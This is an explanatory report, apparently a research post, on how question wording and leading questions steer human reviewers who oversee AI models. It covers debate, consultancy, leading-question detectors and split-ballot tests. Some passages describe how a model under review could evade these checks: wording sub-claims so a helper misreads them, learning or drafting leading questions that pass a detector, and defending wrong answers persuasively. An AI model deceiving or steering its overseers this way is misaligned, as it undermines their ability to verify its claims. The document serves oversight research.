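In another test, Sonnet was given the correct GPQA answers but told to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted only 6% of these wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told it was dealing with a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% for honest mistakes, probably because Sonnet had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too, while its honest mistakes were mostly on hard ones. A weaker helper may therefore be good enough for much of a review but fail on the few sub-claims that most need a good question.

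A model under scrutiny could exploit this by wording its weakest sub-claim so that the helper misreads it. To reduce the risk, overseers could show each new question to the models on both sides and let them object that it doesn't test the sub-claim. Neither model could rewrite the question. The model that benefits from a mistake would probably not object, but the other would have a reason to report it.

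### Letting the reviewer ask

If the reviewer asks the questions, the model no longer directly controls which questions are asked or how they are worded, but it can still influence both through its answers. A reviewer who asks which patients took part might get a long reply about children's doses and spend the next three questions on children. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as evidence only when the reviewer has checked it against something, so merely asking for an explanation produces no evidence in the model's favor.

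When the model argues for one answer, researchers call this arrangement consultancy. It is the single-adviser setup mentioned earlier. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge questions about short stories that only the AI could read. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time and could support its case with verified quotations. In one version, GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant, and a person read the exchange and decided. In another, the person asked the questions and decided. Debate produced more accurate judgments than either version.

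Asking questions didn't improve the debates either, as people were equally accurate with and without the chance to interrupt. The most common error in consultancy was the judge failing to get the important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The wording of a question matters little if the person doesn't know there is something to ask for.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, reports that human judges in that experiment still did better with a consultant than without any help, but that more capable consultants caused more errors when they argued for a false answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared human advisers with less skilled AI ones and found a similar pattern. Judges did worse with the more skilled consultants and better with the more skilled debaters.

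Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the comparison on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using language models instead of people as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one, which leaves little room for follow-up questions, had no significant effect on accuracy. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. The researchers told consultants to answer the judge's questions in whatever way best supported their side, so even a well-worded question could get a slanted reply.

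The models in that study are now old, and they may not question a consultant as people would. Later work has not resolved this, because the simulations by Zhang and colleagues involved no people, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also used weaker models as judges.

An insulin reviewer could have one advantage over the judges of the short stories, who depended on the consultant for every quotation. A reviewer with the patient list can write a question and look up the answer, which the model can't slant. But the reviewer still has to think to ask about kidneys.

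People also write leading questions themselves. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of how people ask chatbots about health, found that users looking for treatment often ask whether a particular drug will work for their condition rather than which drug would be best. A sycophantic model may tell them what they hope to hear. A reviewer who asks "The kidney patients did well, didn't they?" risks the same response. An open question about the patients' medical conditions is safer.

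### Testing a rewriter

Overseers can test a helper on old reviews where experts have since established the facts. Different groups of people, assigned at random, would answer a neutral question, a leading version of it, and the helper's rewrite of the leading version. The share of the wording effect that the rewriting removed is

1 − (rewritten − neutral) / (leading − neutral),

where each word stands for the rate of mistaken answers to that version. If the rates are 17%, 14% and 32%, in the order rewritten, neutral and leading, the helper has removed 83% of the effect.

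Finding the original effect takes about 80 answers to each version, but showing that the remaining effect is small takes about 2,300 to each, enough to tell 17% from 14%. Overseers should test true sub-claims as well as false ones, because otherwise a helper whose questions make people say "no" to everything would look excellent. They should also have the helper rewrite some neutral questions to check whether it adds a slant of its own.

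A test of whether a helper reduces wording effects needs human respondents. People often say "yes" regardless of what a question is about, a tendency called acquiescence. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites an experiment by Braun in which language models leaned towards "no" when questions asked them to agree with something. Moore and colleagues found that large models were at least as consistent as people when the wording changed. In a test with simulated reviewers, a helper could therefore seem to remove a wording effect that those reviewers never had, or fail to remove one that affects only people.

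A separate test is needed to confirm that the rewritten question still checks the sub-claim. A helper that turned every question into "Does a patient list exist?" would remove the wording effect completely, but the answers would no longer verify the sub-claims. One option is to have people rate how similar two texts are. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) used a five-point scale on which 5 means "completely equivalent" and 4 means only unimportant details differ. For verification, a 4 may not be good enough, because raters might not know which details are important. A reviewer without medical training could easily think that "reduced kidney function" and "an eGFR below 30" differ only in detail.

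Experts could instead make up several versions of the patient list, including one with no kidney patients, one with a single mild case, and one where the developers turned kidney patients away before the tests. If any list makes the sub-claim false but the correct answer to the rewritten question is still "yes", the helper's rewrite doesn't match the sub-claim. The experts should compare the rewrite with the sub-claim rather than the original question, because a helper that removes a false presupposition is supposed to change the original's meaning.

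A helper may pass both tests on existing questions but fail on later ones, because a model trained with the helper in place may learn to write questions or sub-claims that the helper handles badly. Overseers would need to repeat the tests on what the model writes after that training.

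## Can reviewers or classifiers recognise a leading question?

Experts and software can pick out some questions that look leading, but how a question looks doesn't reliably predict whether it changes people's answers. Screening questions first is still worth trying, because measuring a wording effect takes dozens of human answers to each version, while an expert can assess a question in a few minutes and a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) can do it in less than a second. Overseers could also give language models several wordings of a question and see whether the models' answers change, although models may not respond to wording as people do.

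### Looking leading and changing answers

Almost anyone would recognise "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" as a leading question. But it should change few answers when reviewers have a short, clear patient list, so a checker who correctly flags the wording there would prevent few mistakes.

The order of questions can also change answers, even when nothing is wrong with their wording. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Both groups answered the same two questions, so nobody could have found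 these effects by reading either question alone.

Overseers therefore have to decide whether a checker should flag questions that look leading or questions that change reviewers' answers. A ban on questions that look leading is easy to explain and removes the crudest pressure on reviewers. But wrong verdicts come from questions that change answers, and someone who only reads a question can only predict whether it will have that effect.

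### How well experts find faulty questions

Survey organisations often ask experts to review a questionnaire before using it. Olson (2010) noted that researchers had paid little attention to how well this works. Olson had six experts rate questions from two surveys that had validation data, to compare their ratings with the quality of the answers. Overseers could do the same with old reviews where the facts are now known.

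*Evaluating Survey Questions*, by Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, compared expert reviews of 15 survey questions with four other evaluation methods. These included cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question, and latent class analysis, which estimates error rates from the pattern of answers to several questions about the same thing. The methods often disagreed about which questions were better. But the experts' ratings agreed considerably with the latent class results, and the cognitive interviews agreed with estimates of validity, or how well a question measures what it is supposed to measure.

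The agreement with latent class analysis suggests that experts can partly predict how people will answer. However, the sample was only 15 questions, and the experts were judging general quality. Unlike many faulty questions, a leading question can be clear, short and easy to answer, so a review of general quality may miss it.

*How do question evaluation methods compare in predicting problems observed in typical survey conditions?* tested whether expert review and four other methods could predict missing answers, slow answers and signs of trouble during interviews. It found partial support for the ideas that the methods predict best in combination and that a method predicts better the more directly it observes people answering. But someone who reads "don't they?" and says yes may answer quickly and show no sign of trouble. Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and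 Evaluating Survey Questions*, make a similar point about closed questions, which people can misunderstand without showing it. So an expert could predict hesitation well but mistaken agreement poorly.

People also disagree to some extent about what is wrong with a question. In *Examining expert reviews as a pretest method*, DeMaio and Landreth (2004) sorted the problems that experts had noted into categories, and the two of them agreed on the category 76.3% of the time. In the questionnaire study by Adhikari and colleagues, experts found a model's revised statements more biased than the originals, but other participants did not. The experts may have noticed a real problem that the others missed, or they may have objected to wording that has no effect on ordinary readers. We can't tell which from the ratings, because nobody compared them with changes in people's answers.

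### Automated tools and classifiers

*A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) describes two existing software tools for checking survey questions. The Question Understanding Aid (QUAID) looks for linguistic features that may cause problems, and the Survey Quality Prediction tool (SQP) works from a coded description of the question. A tool that reads only the text would have found no difference between the two halves of the Clinton and Gore poll.

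Such tools also need to account for who will answer. *Discussion Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions*, a reply to Yan and colleagues that compares 13 procedures, says a procedure should ideally indicate how respondents' lack of knowledge affects their answers. In oversight, a question about "adequate renal coverage" might lead a reviewer without medical training to say yes but have no effect on a kidney specialist.

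In *Politics of Questions in News*, Bros, Barbini and colleagues (2026) built a more recent classifier to sort the questions in more than 1.2 million French-language news articles into six types, including leading questions. They had a large language model label a sample, kept the labels in which it expressed high confidence, and trained a smaller model on them. They defined leading questions as those that guide the reader toward a particular answer or interpretation, typically through presuppositions or value judgments. One example, from a Swiss newspaper, asks whether deputies are "suffocating their own Parliament".

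Two figures describe how well a classifier finds one type of question. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the types, with each type counting equally. A perfect classifier scores 1.

Bros and colleagues reported that the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the large model's labels, but only 0.51 against human labels for 516 questions. It found 38% of the 39 questions that humans had labelled as leading, and 68% of the questions it labelled as leading were correct. It often mistook leading questions for rhetorical questions or for questions that introduce a topic. Questions like the one ending in "don't they?" belonged to a separate type, tag questions, and the classifier found only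 half of those.

The task is difficult partly because the types overlap, but people did better at it. Two annotators gave the same type to 84% of the questions they both labelled. Their kappa was about 0.78, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The drop from 0.69 to 0.51 also points to a risk for overseers who test a detector against another model's labels, since the detector can learn that model's mistakes and score well by repeating them.

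These scores may not predict how well a detector would do on verification questions. News questions are varied, and many are addressed to readers who never answer. Verification questions are shorter and more alike, so a detector trained on them could be more accurate. But human labels would still reflect annotators' opinions of the wording, and nobody measured whether the questions labelled as leading influenced readers.

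### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if leading questions are rare. Suppose 1% of questions are leading, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 questions, it flags 90 of the 100 leading ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of questions that are leading, s the share of leading questions that the detector flags, and f the share of sound questions that it flags, then

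share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the results are:

| Leading questions | Flags that are right | Leading questions among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If training has made leading questions common, a question the detector flags is more likely to be leading, but so is a question it passes.

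The same calculation suggests that the French classifier would be less precise where leading questions are rarer. Bros and colleagues chose the articles for their human-labelled sample so that every type of question would appear, and 7.6% of the questions in it were leading. The reported precision and recall imply about 15 correct flags and 7 false ones. If only 1% of the questions had been leading, about one in five flags from a classifier with the same error rates would have been correct.

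How much harm false alarms do depends on what overseers do with a flag. If they reject any program that has a flagged question, a program with ten neutral questions has a 40% chance of rejection, because

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

It would be more sensible to have another author rewrite flagged questions. Out of 10,000 questions, 585 would need rewriting, including 90 of the 100 leading ones. The other 495 rewrites would be unnecessary, and a rewrite can change a question's meaning, but whenever one looks doubtful, overseers could also show reviewers the original and compare the answers.

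### Authors who learn to pass the check

A detector's accuracy on ordinary questions overstates how accurate it will be against an author selected for evading it. The 90% in the example is an average over the leading questions in a test set, but the author chooses which questions the detector has to classify later.

Suppose that nine in ten of the leading questions in the test set have obvious signs such as tag endings, and the detector catches 99% of these. The others rely on a subtle presupposition, and it catches 9% of them. Overall, it catches

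0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 90%.

Suppose developers discard every flagged question and train the author to write more questions like the ones that passed. Among the leading questions that passed, 91% are subtle. If the author's next leading questions have the same mix, the detector catches only 17% of them, and about 9% after another round, without either the detector or the author becoming more capable.

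An author can get a similar result without training if it can test drafts on the detector. If each draft of a leading question has an independent 10% chance of passing, an author who writes 22 drafts has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Language models can write 22 drafts in seconds. Overseers should therefore hide the detector's results from the author and count the drafts the detector rejects.

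Human reviewers have the same weakness if they look for the same signs each time. When the model writing the questions is also rewarded for "yes" answers, filtering out questions that look leading tends to leave questions that change answers without looking leading. Overseers would have to keep adding such questions to the detector's training data, and they would need tests on people to find them.

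### Language models as trial respondents

Language models could help with these less obvious cases by acting as trial respondents. Before any reviewer sees a question, overseers would give models several wordings of it and check whether the answers differ. Because this method compares answers rather than looking for suspicious wording, it could in principle catch a leading question that looks neutral.

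Several studies from 2026 measured how wording affects models' answers. None of them tested the same questions on people, so they can't establish that people react the same way.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* tested tag questions on 106 models. The questions were about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat, and the models had to reply "yes" or "no". Each decision appeared in three wordings, and each wording had a neutral version, one ending in "right?" and one ending in "maybe?". The table shows how often the models agreed on average.

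| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? (only Luna mentioned) | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Is Luna the better choice? (Luna and Willow mentioned) | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, adding "right?" made the models less likely to agree, by 1.4 to 17 points depending on the neutral question used for comparison. When the question mentioned only one option, older models tended to agree slightly more after "right?" and newer ones less. The effect was +4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and −28 for its GPT-6.1 Sol. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models agreed more when the user stated the same preference without "right?", so resistance to pressure from the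 user doesn't fully explain why "right?" lowered their agreement.

Refusals to choose may account for some of the lower agreement, because the study couldn't distinguish them from "no" answers. A person checked 47 longer replies that began with "no" and judged 24 of them to be refusals or "it depends".

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers, which are more like verification questions. They wrote 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In law, for example, a model might have to say whether someone's problem was a matter for the courts or a consumer issue. Nine open models answered the text questions. On multiple-choice questions, they were right 55–62% of the time with neutral wording, 70–90% when the question favoured the correct option, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. Two of the nine did slightly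 better when the question favoured a wrong option than when the wording was neutral.

The wording affected some models much more than others. When the question only named an option, Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time if the option was correct and 28% if it was wrong, a gap of 60 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was 6 points. Overseers who used only one of these models would reach very different conclusions about the same question depending on which one they used.

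Kim and colleagues also found that no model correctly answered every yes-or-no version of even one case. This is a strict standard, since each case had at least 54 such versions. The models averaged only 52–61% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so many errors probably had little to do with wording.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested a situation closer to that of a reviewer who has the evidence. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked them opposite versions of the same question, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work. Another model judged which conclusion each answer supported. Answers to opposite versions reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for two answers to the same positive version.

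Having the evidence did not remove the wording effect, but the effect was small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency. When asked an identical question twice, the models gave different answers about 24% of the time. Overseers who tried each wording only once would mistake much of this inconsistency for an effect of wording. The wording effect grew to about 8 points in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view.

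### Do models react as people do?

Question wording sometimes seems to shift models' answers in the same direction as people's. The models Kim and colleagues tested mostly moved toward the option the question named, as people might. In Yun and colleagues' medical study, the pair of questions with the largest effect was "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which resembles Harris's question about how tall or short a basketball player was. But they measured only whether the two conclusions agreed, so their result doesn't show whether "ineffective" made the answers more negative.

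People may react to "right?" in the opposite way from newer models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites research on conversation in which adding a tag to a statement pushes the listener toward confirming it. If reviewers react in the same way, overseers who rely on a panel of newer models would conclude that "right?" reduces "yes" answers when it increases them. They could avoid the most serious mistakes by treating a change in either direction as a warning, but they would still miss cases where the models' reactions cancel out, as they nearly did when the question mentioned both cat names.

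The size of an effect is even harder to transfer from models to people. Kang had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer pairs of questions either directly or in the role of a survey respondent, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for 17 of 18 pairs when the model answered directly and for 7 of 8 when it answered as a respondent. Gallup's respondents were divided, so a change in question order could move Clinton's rating from 50% to 57%. A model that is nearly certain of its answer will either show no effect or switch completely. Changing which label stood for "yes" also changed several of Kang's results. Other models may not behave this way, but overseers should check whether they do before treating a model's probabilities as the percentages of people who would give each answer.

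Research on ordinary survey questions is also mixed. Kang cites Tjuatja and colleagues, who document human-like response biases in language models. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites the same work for finding that models trained on human feedback were less sensitive to agreement-phrased questions than models without that training. The models most readily available to overseers have usually had this training.

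Overseers could test how far to trust a panel of models by giving it question pairs for which they already have human results. Those results should be unpublished, because famous experiments such as the disease problem are probably in the models' training data and the models may recognise them. The test should include pairs where the change in wording affected people's answers and pairs where it didn't, with evidence like that in a real review.

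If a panel of models could predict even moderately well which questions sway people, it could help overseers decide which questions to test on people first. Testing two wordings of 1,000 questions with 80 people per wording takes 160,000 answers. Testing only the 100 questions on which the models' answers changed most between wordings takes 16,000. Overseers would also need to test a random sample of the other 900, since some of those may influence people without affecting models, and a question author trained to pass the panel would write more questions of that kind.

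## Can split samples and reversed questions measure the steering?

Overseers can measure how much a question's wording changes reviewers' answers by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Survey researchers call this a split ballot. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether a question looks leading. But small effects take thousands of answers to detect, and the comparison doesn't show which wording leads to more accurate answers.

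### How a split ballot works

Suppose 200 people review the insulin program with the same evidence. A computer randomly gives 100 of them the neutral question "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" and the other 100 the version ending in "don't they?" Because the assignment is random, the groups should be about equally knowledgeable, careful and willing to agree. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

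If p₁ is the share of "yes" answers to the leading version and p₂ the share to the neutral one, the estimated wording effect is p₁ − p₂. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. If 60% say yes to the leading version and 45% to the neutral one (invented figures), the effect is 15 points and the standard error is 7. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 1 point to 29. The wording probably matters, but the overseers can't tell whether it matters a little or a lot.

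Wording effects are even harder to detect in very small groups. In Runestone Academy's *Example 3.1*, a statistics exercise, 8 of 11 students said their college should allow speeches that might incite violence, and 12 of 14 others said it should not forbid them. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −19 to 45.

### Forbid and allow

In 1941, Donald Rugg published the best-known split-ballot test of a pair of opposite words. He asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Klein and colleagues give the figures as 62% and 46%. Both pairs could come from the same data if about one in six people had no opinion and Frankovic's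 percentages exclude them.

Later experiments found gaps of very different sizes. Frankovic reports two from the 1989 General Social Survey, a large American survey:

| Subject | Would not allow | Would forbid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (Rugg) | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Marriages between black and white people (1989) | 32% | 19% | 13 points |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% | 1 point |

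In New Zealand, also in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that it should forbid them.

Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment with 6,292 people, and the effect was statistically significant in 97% of their 36 samples. If the two groups were equal in size, their test result implies a gap of 66 to 70 points, more than three times Rugg's. Because that is far above the other results, the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it usually is.

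A 1999 meta-analysis by Bregje Holleman combined many forbid/allow experiments. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarises its finding that people are generally more likely to say no to "forbid" than yes to "allow". The effect is large on average, but it varies so much between experiments that some will show the reverse.

In 1974, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether someone should be "allowed to speak" against religion, and others whether that person should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in only five: the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands. They argue that mentioning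 freedom raises support only where people especially value it, though some of the other samples may have missed a small effect by chance.

All of these questions ask for opinions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how wording affects factual checks. The variation is more relevant because it means overseers can't assume that a word has the same effect on every subject or every group of reviewers. They need to test it on the people who will do the reviewing, with the evidence those people will have.

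### How many people it takes

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed for each wording is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When about half the answers are "yes", this simplifies to 3.92 divided by the square of the effect:

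| Wording effect | People per wording |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. It takes fewer people when the share giving an answer is near 0% or 100%, because responses then vary less, so detecting the 18-point broken-glass effect takes only about 80 people per wording.

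Testing for a five-point effect on a single question takes 3,140 people. Testing all ten insulin questions separately takes 31,400 answers, or about 260 hours of work at 30 seconds per answer. Frankovic says double-digit effects are the exception in surveys, so overseers will probably need the larger samples more often than the smaller ones.

Samples that are too small can make a real effect look unreliable. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment about communist reporters, asking about American reporters first had a clear effect in the combined data but a significant one in only 36% of the samples. Their test result implies a difference of at most about 15 points, and detecting a difference of that size reliably takes roughly 170 people per version. Most of the samples had fewer than 130 people in total.

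### Pooling answers across questions

Overseers can collect fewer answers per question if they test whether a model's wording steers people on average, instead of testing each question separately. If every question had the same five-point effect, the 1,570 answers per wording could come from ten questions with 157 answers each, or from 100 questions with about 16 each.

Overseers have to score each answer by whether it favours the model. Suppose that "yes" favours the model on half the questions and "no" on the other half, and that the model's wording always adds five percentage points to the favourable answer. The average share of favourable answers rises by five points, but the average share of "yes" answers doesn't change because the increases and decreases cancel out. Overseers should decide which answer is favourable before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose the scoring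 that makes the model look guilty or innocent.

In practice, the effect will differ from question to question. Let k be the number of questions, n the number of answers to each wording of each question, and τ the standard deviation of the true wording effects. With answers near 50%, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √( τ²/k + 1/(2kn) ).

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second term. The table shows how many answers per wording of each question it takes to detect an average effect of five points, both when the effect is always the same and when τ is 10 points.

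| Questions | Same effect every time | Effects vary (τ = 10 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 53 | No number is enough |
| 40 | 40 | 183 |
| 50 | 32 | 85 |
| 100 | 16 | 23 |
| 200 | 8 | 10 |

The middle column is enough if overseers only care about the average effect in the questions they tested. The right-hand column applies if they want to draw a conclusion about the model's questions in general, including ones it hasn't written yet. Overseers could therefore never establish a general habit from the ten insulin questions alone, but they could combine those questions with ones from other reviews.

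Pooling can also hide the most dangerous kind of steering. If a model words 99 questions neutrally and steers people by 50 points on the one about a false sub-claim, the average effect is only half a point, and detecting it would take about 157,000 answers per wording. Giving each wording of all 100 questions to 20 people and examining each question separately would take only 4,000 answers in total. This would probably reveal the steered question, along with about five false alarms that overseers could retest.

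Each reviewer can answer many questions, as long as a computer chooses the wording separately for each question. Everyone then gets a mixture of versions, so one person's habit of agreeing affects both sides of the comparison. But a leading question may influence the answer to a later neutral question, as the verb did in the broken-glass experiment. The measured effect would then be too small.

### Correcting for acquiescence

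A neutral question can also get too many "yes" answers because of acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Overseers can measure this with a polarity-reversed pair, two versions of a question worded so that the same fact calls for "yes" in one and "no" in the other.

Suppose 70% of one group say yes to "the tests are adequate" and 50% of another group say yes to "the tests are inadequate". If everyone held one of these two views and reported it accurately, the percentages would add up to 100. They add up to 120. Let T be the share who truly think the tests are adequate and A the number of points that acquiescence adds to "yes" in each version:

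T + A = 70%

(100% − T) + A = 50%

Adding the equations gives 100% + 2A = 120%, so A is 10 points. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2T − 100% = 20%, so T is 60%. Averaging the 70% who said yes to "adequate" with the 50% who did not say yes to "inadequate" also gives T = 60%. With 100 people per version, the confidence interval for T is about 53% to 67%, and for A about 3 to 17 points.

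Hill and Roberts (2023) use the same additive model in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. They note that the model relies on the untested assumption that acquiescence is, on average, equally strong in both versions. They recommend reporting the results for each version alongside the corrected figure.

In a slightly different model, a fixed share of people always say yes and the rest report their views. If 70% say yes to "adequate" and 50% to "inadequate", the always-yes group is 20% of people, and 62.5% of the others think the tests are adequate. This matches the additive model's 60% overall if the always-yes group's real views are evenly split. The gap between the models grows with acquiescence. With 90% and 60%, the additive model would give 65% true agreement, while the other would give 80% among the people who report their views.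 We can't tell which model is right from the two percentages alone.

Overseers also have to decide how to count "cannot tell". Hill and Roberts count it as not endorsing the original claim in either version. Suppose 50% said yes to "inadequate", 30% said no and 20% chose "cannot tell". The corrected agreement with "adequate" would then be the average of 70% and 30%, which is 50%. Counting "cannot tell" as "no" would give 60%.

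### Separating acquiescence from leading wording

A reversed pair can't correct for a leading question unless overseers also test a neutral version. Suppose 75% of people say yes to "The tests are adequate, aren't they?", and 50% say yes to the neutral statement that the tests are inadequate. The formula gives 12.5 points of acquiescence and 62.5% true agreement. If 70% would have said yes to a neutral statement that the tests are adequate, the real figures are 10 points and 60%. "Aren't they?" added five points to the yes answers, and the formula wrongly counts half of them as true agreement.

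With three groups, overseers can separate the wording effect from acquiescence. The wording effect is the difference between the leading and neutral versions, 75 − 70 = 5 points. Overseers can then use the neutral version and its reverse to calculate the acquiescence and the corrected agreement. The third group requires 50% more people, and the calculation still depends on the additive model's assumptions.

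### What reversed questions have found

Hill and Roberts tested 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts in six surveys in the United States and China. They randomly gave people either the original version of each question or one with the opposite meaning. In 52 of the 53 pairs, more people endorsed the original claim when endorsing it meant saying yes. If each difference had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in 100 trillion. Some of the differences were too small to be convincing alone, but pooling them revealed the pattern.

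The differences were sometimes very large. For example, 53% of Americans agreed that Donald Trump had refused, at the third presidential debate of 2016, to say whether he would concede if he lost. Only 32% disagreed with the reversed statement, that he had not refused. The correction puts agreement at about 43%. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the problem on factual questions. People had to answer most of these questions from memory, so the figures apply best to long reviews.

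The result also depends on the reviewers. Hill and Roberts first reported more acquiescence among people with less education. In a 2025 correction, they explained that the survey company had recorded missing education data for 14 people as −3105, and that fixing this reversed the relationship. In August 2025, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated some of the questions and added new ones, using both the company's successor platform and a second panel with better-quality responses. The average gap between question versions was about 12 points on the successor platform and 5 on the second panel, where education made no difference. The paper attributes the reversed relationship to inattentive and dishonest respondents, whom attention checks did not fully screen out.

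Overseers should therefore measure acquiescence among their own reviewers. If they applied a 12-point gap from a careless online panel to careful reviewers, they would doubt some correct "yes" answers. Recruiting reviewers carefully may also help more than a statistical correction.

### When the reversed question is not the opposite

"Not allow" and "forbid" have the same practical result, but people don't treat them as equivalent. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook feature. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* proposes that people without a strong view say no to both "forbid" and "allow" because they want neither to ban something nor to approve it, and supports this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes that people hold similar attitudes whichever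 verb they read but translate them into answers differently, and that the two questions are equally valid.

These explanations are a problem for the correction. Suppose 40% of reviewers say yes to "the tests are adequate" and 35% say yes to "the tests are inadequate". The formula gives acquiescence of −12.5 points and true agreement of 52.5%. But perhaps 25% of the reviewers think the tests are mediocre and honestly reject both descriptions. The correction would count half of them as believing that the tests are adequate.

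The assumption that the two wordings push answers equally far in opposite directions can also fail. If it held, a balanced question that offered both words should get results midway between the two versions. Kamoen and colleagues tested this in twelve split ballots in which Dutch readers rated texts using 13 pairs of opposites, such as "personal" and "impersonal". For five pairs, wording had an overall effect, and people rated the text more favourably when the question used the negative word. The difference for "personal" and "impersonal" averaged 0.59 on a scale of about seven points. Answers to the balanced questions were largely the same as answers to the positive ones, so averaging the positive and negative versions would have given a different result from asking the balanced question.

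Factual questions are easier to reverse because there is no middle position between including kidney patients and not including them. But adding "not" can confuse people. Someone who answers "no" to "Do the tests not include patients with kidney disease?" might mean that the tests do include them or that they don't. In Hill and Roberts's study, only one pair went the other way, by 12.5 points. It asked whether the US government planned the 9/11 attacks, and they suspect that they phrased the negative version badly. The overall pattern remained when they used only the 35 pairs whose meanings were clearly opposite.

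Overseers could avoid "yes" and "no" by showing both statements and asking which is more likely true. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, does this for questions about misinformation and then asks people how confident they are. Hill and Roberts expect this to reduce acquiescence more than the usual formats do, although the confidence question may still need correcting. In the insulin review, people would choose between "The tests included patients with kidney disease" and "The tests did not include patients with kidney disease". This works for facts with two possibilities, but a reviewer who thinks the testing was mediocre would again have no suitable option.

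### What the comparison can miss

A split ballot can only reveal differences between the versions, so it misses any problem they share. Suppose 60% of the people asked "Is the kidney-disease group large enough?" say yes, and 40% of those asked "Is the kidney-disease group too small?" say yes. Both versions suggest that 60% consider the group large enough, with no sign of acquiescence, but both questions presuppose a group that doesn't exist. A split ballot also can't show the effect of leaving a question out of both versions, because there are no answers to compare. If everyone gets the questions in the same misleading order, the answers to both versions may lean the same way.

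Overseers should give the two versions to different people and keep the groups from discussing them, because people who see both and recognise the pair will try to answer consistently. This seems to have happened when Americans who had just claimed a right for their own journalists extended it to the communist reporters. Similarly, a reviewer who has said that the tests are adequate is likely to deny that they are inadequate, however much the first question's wording influenced that answer. The two answers would then agree, and the wording effect would seem to disappear.

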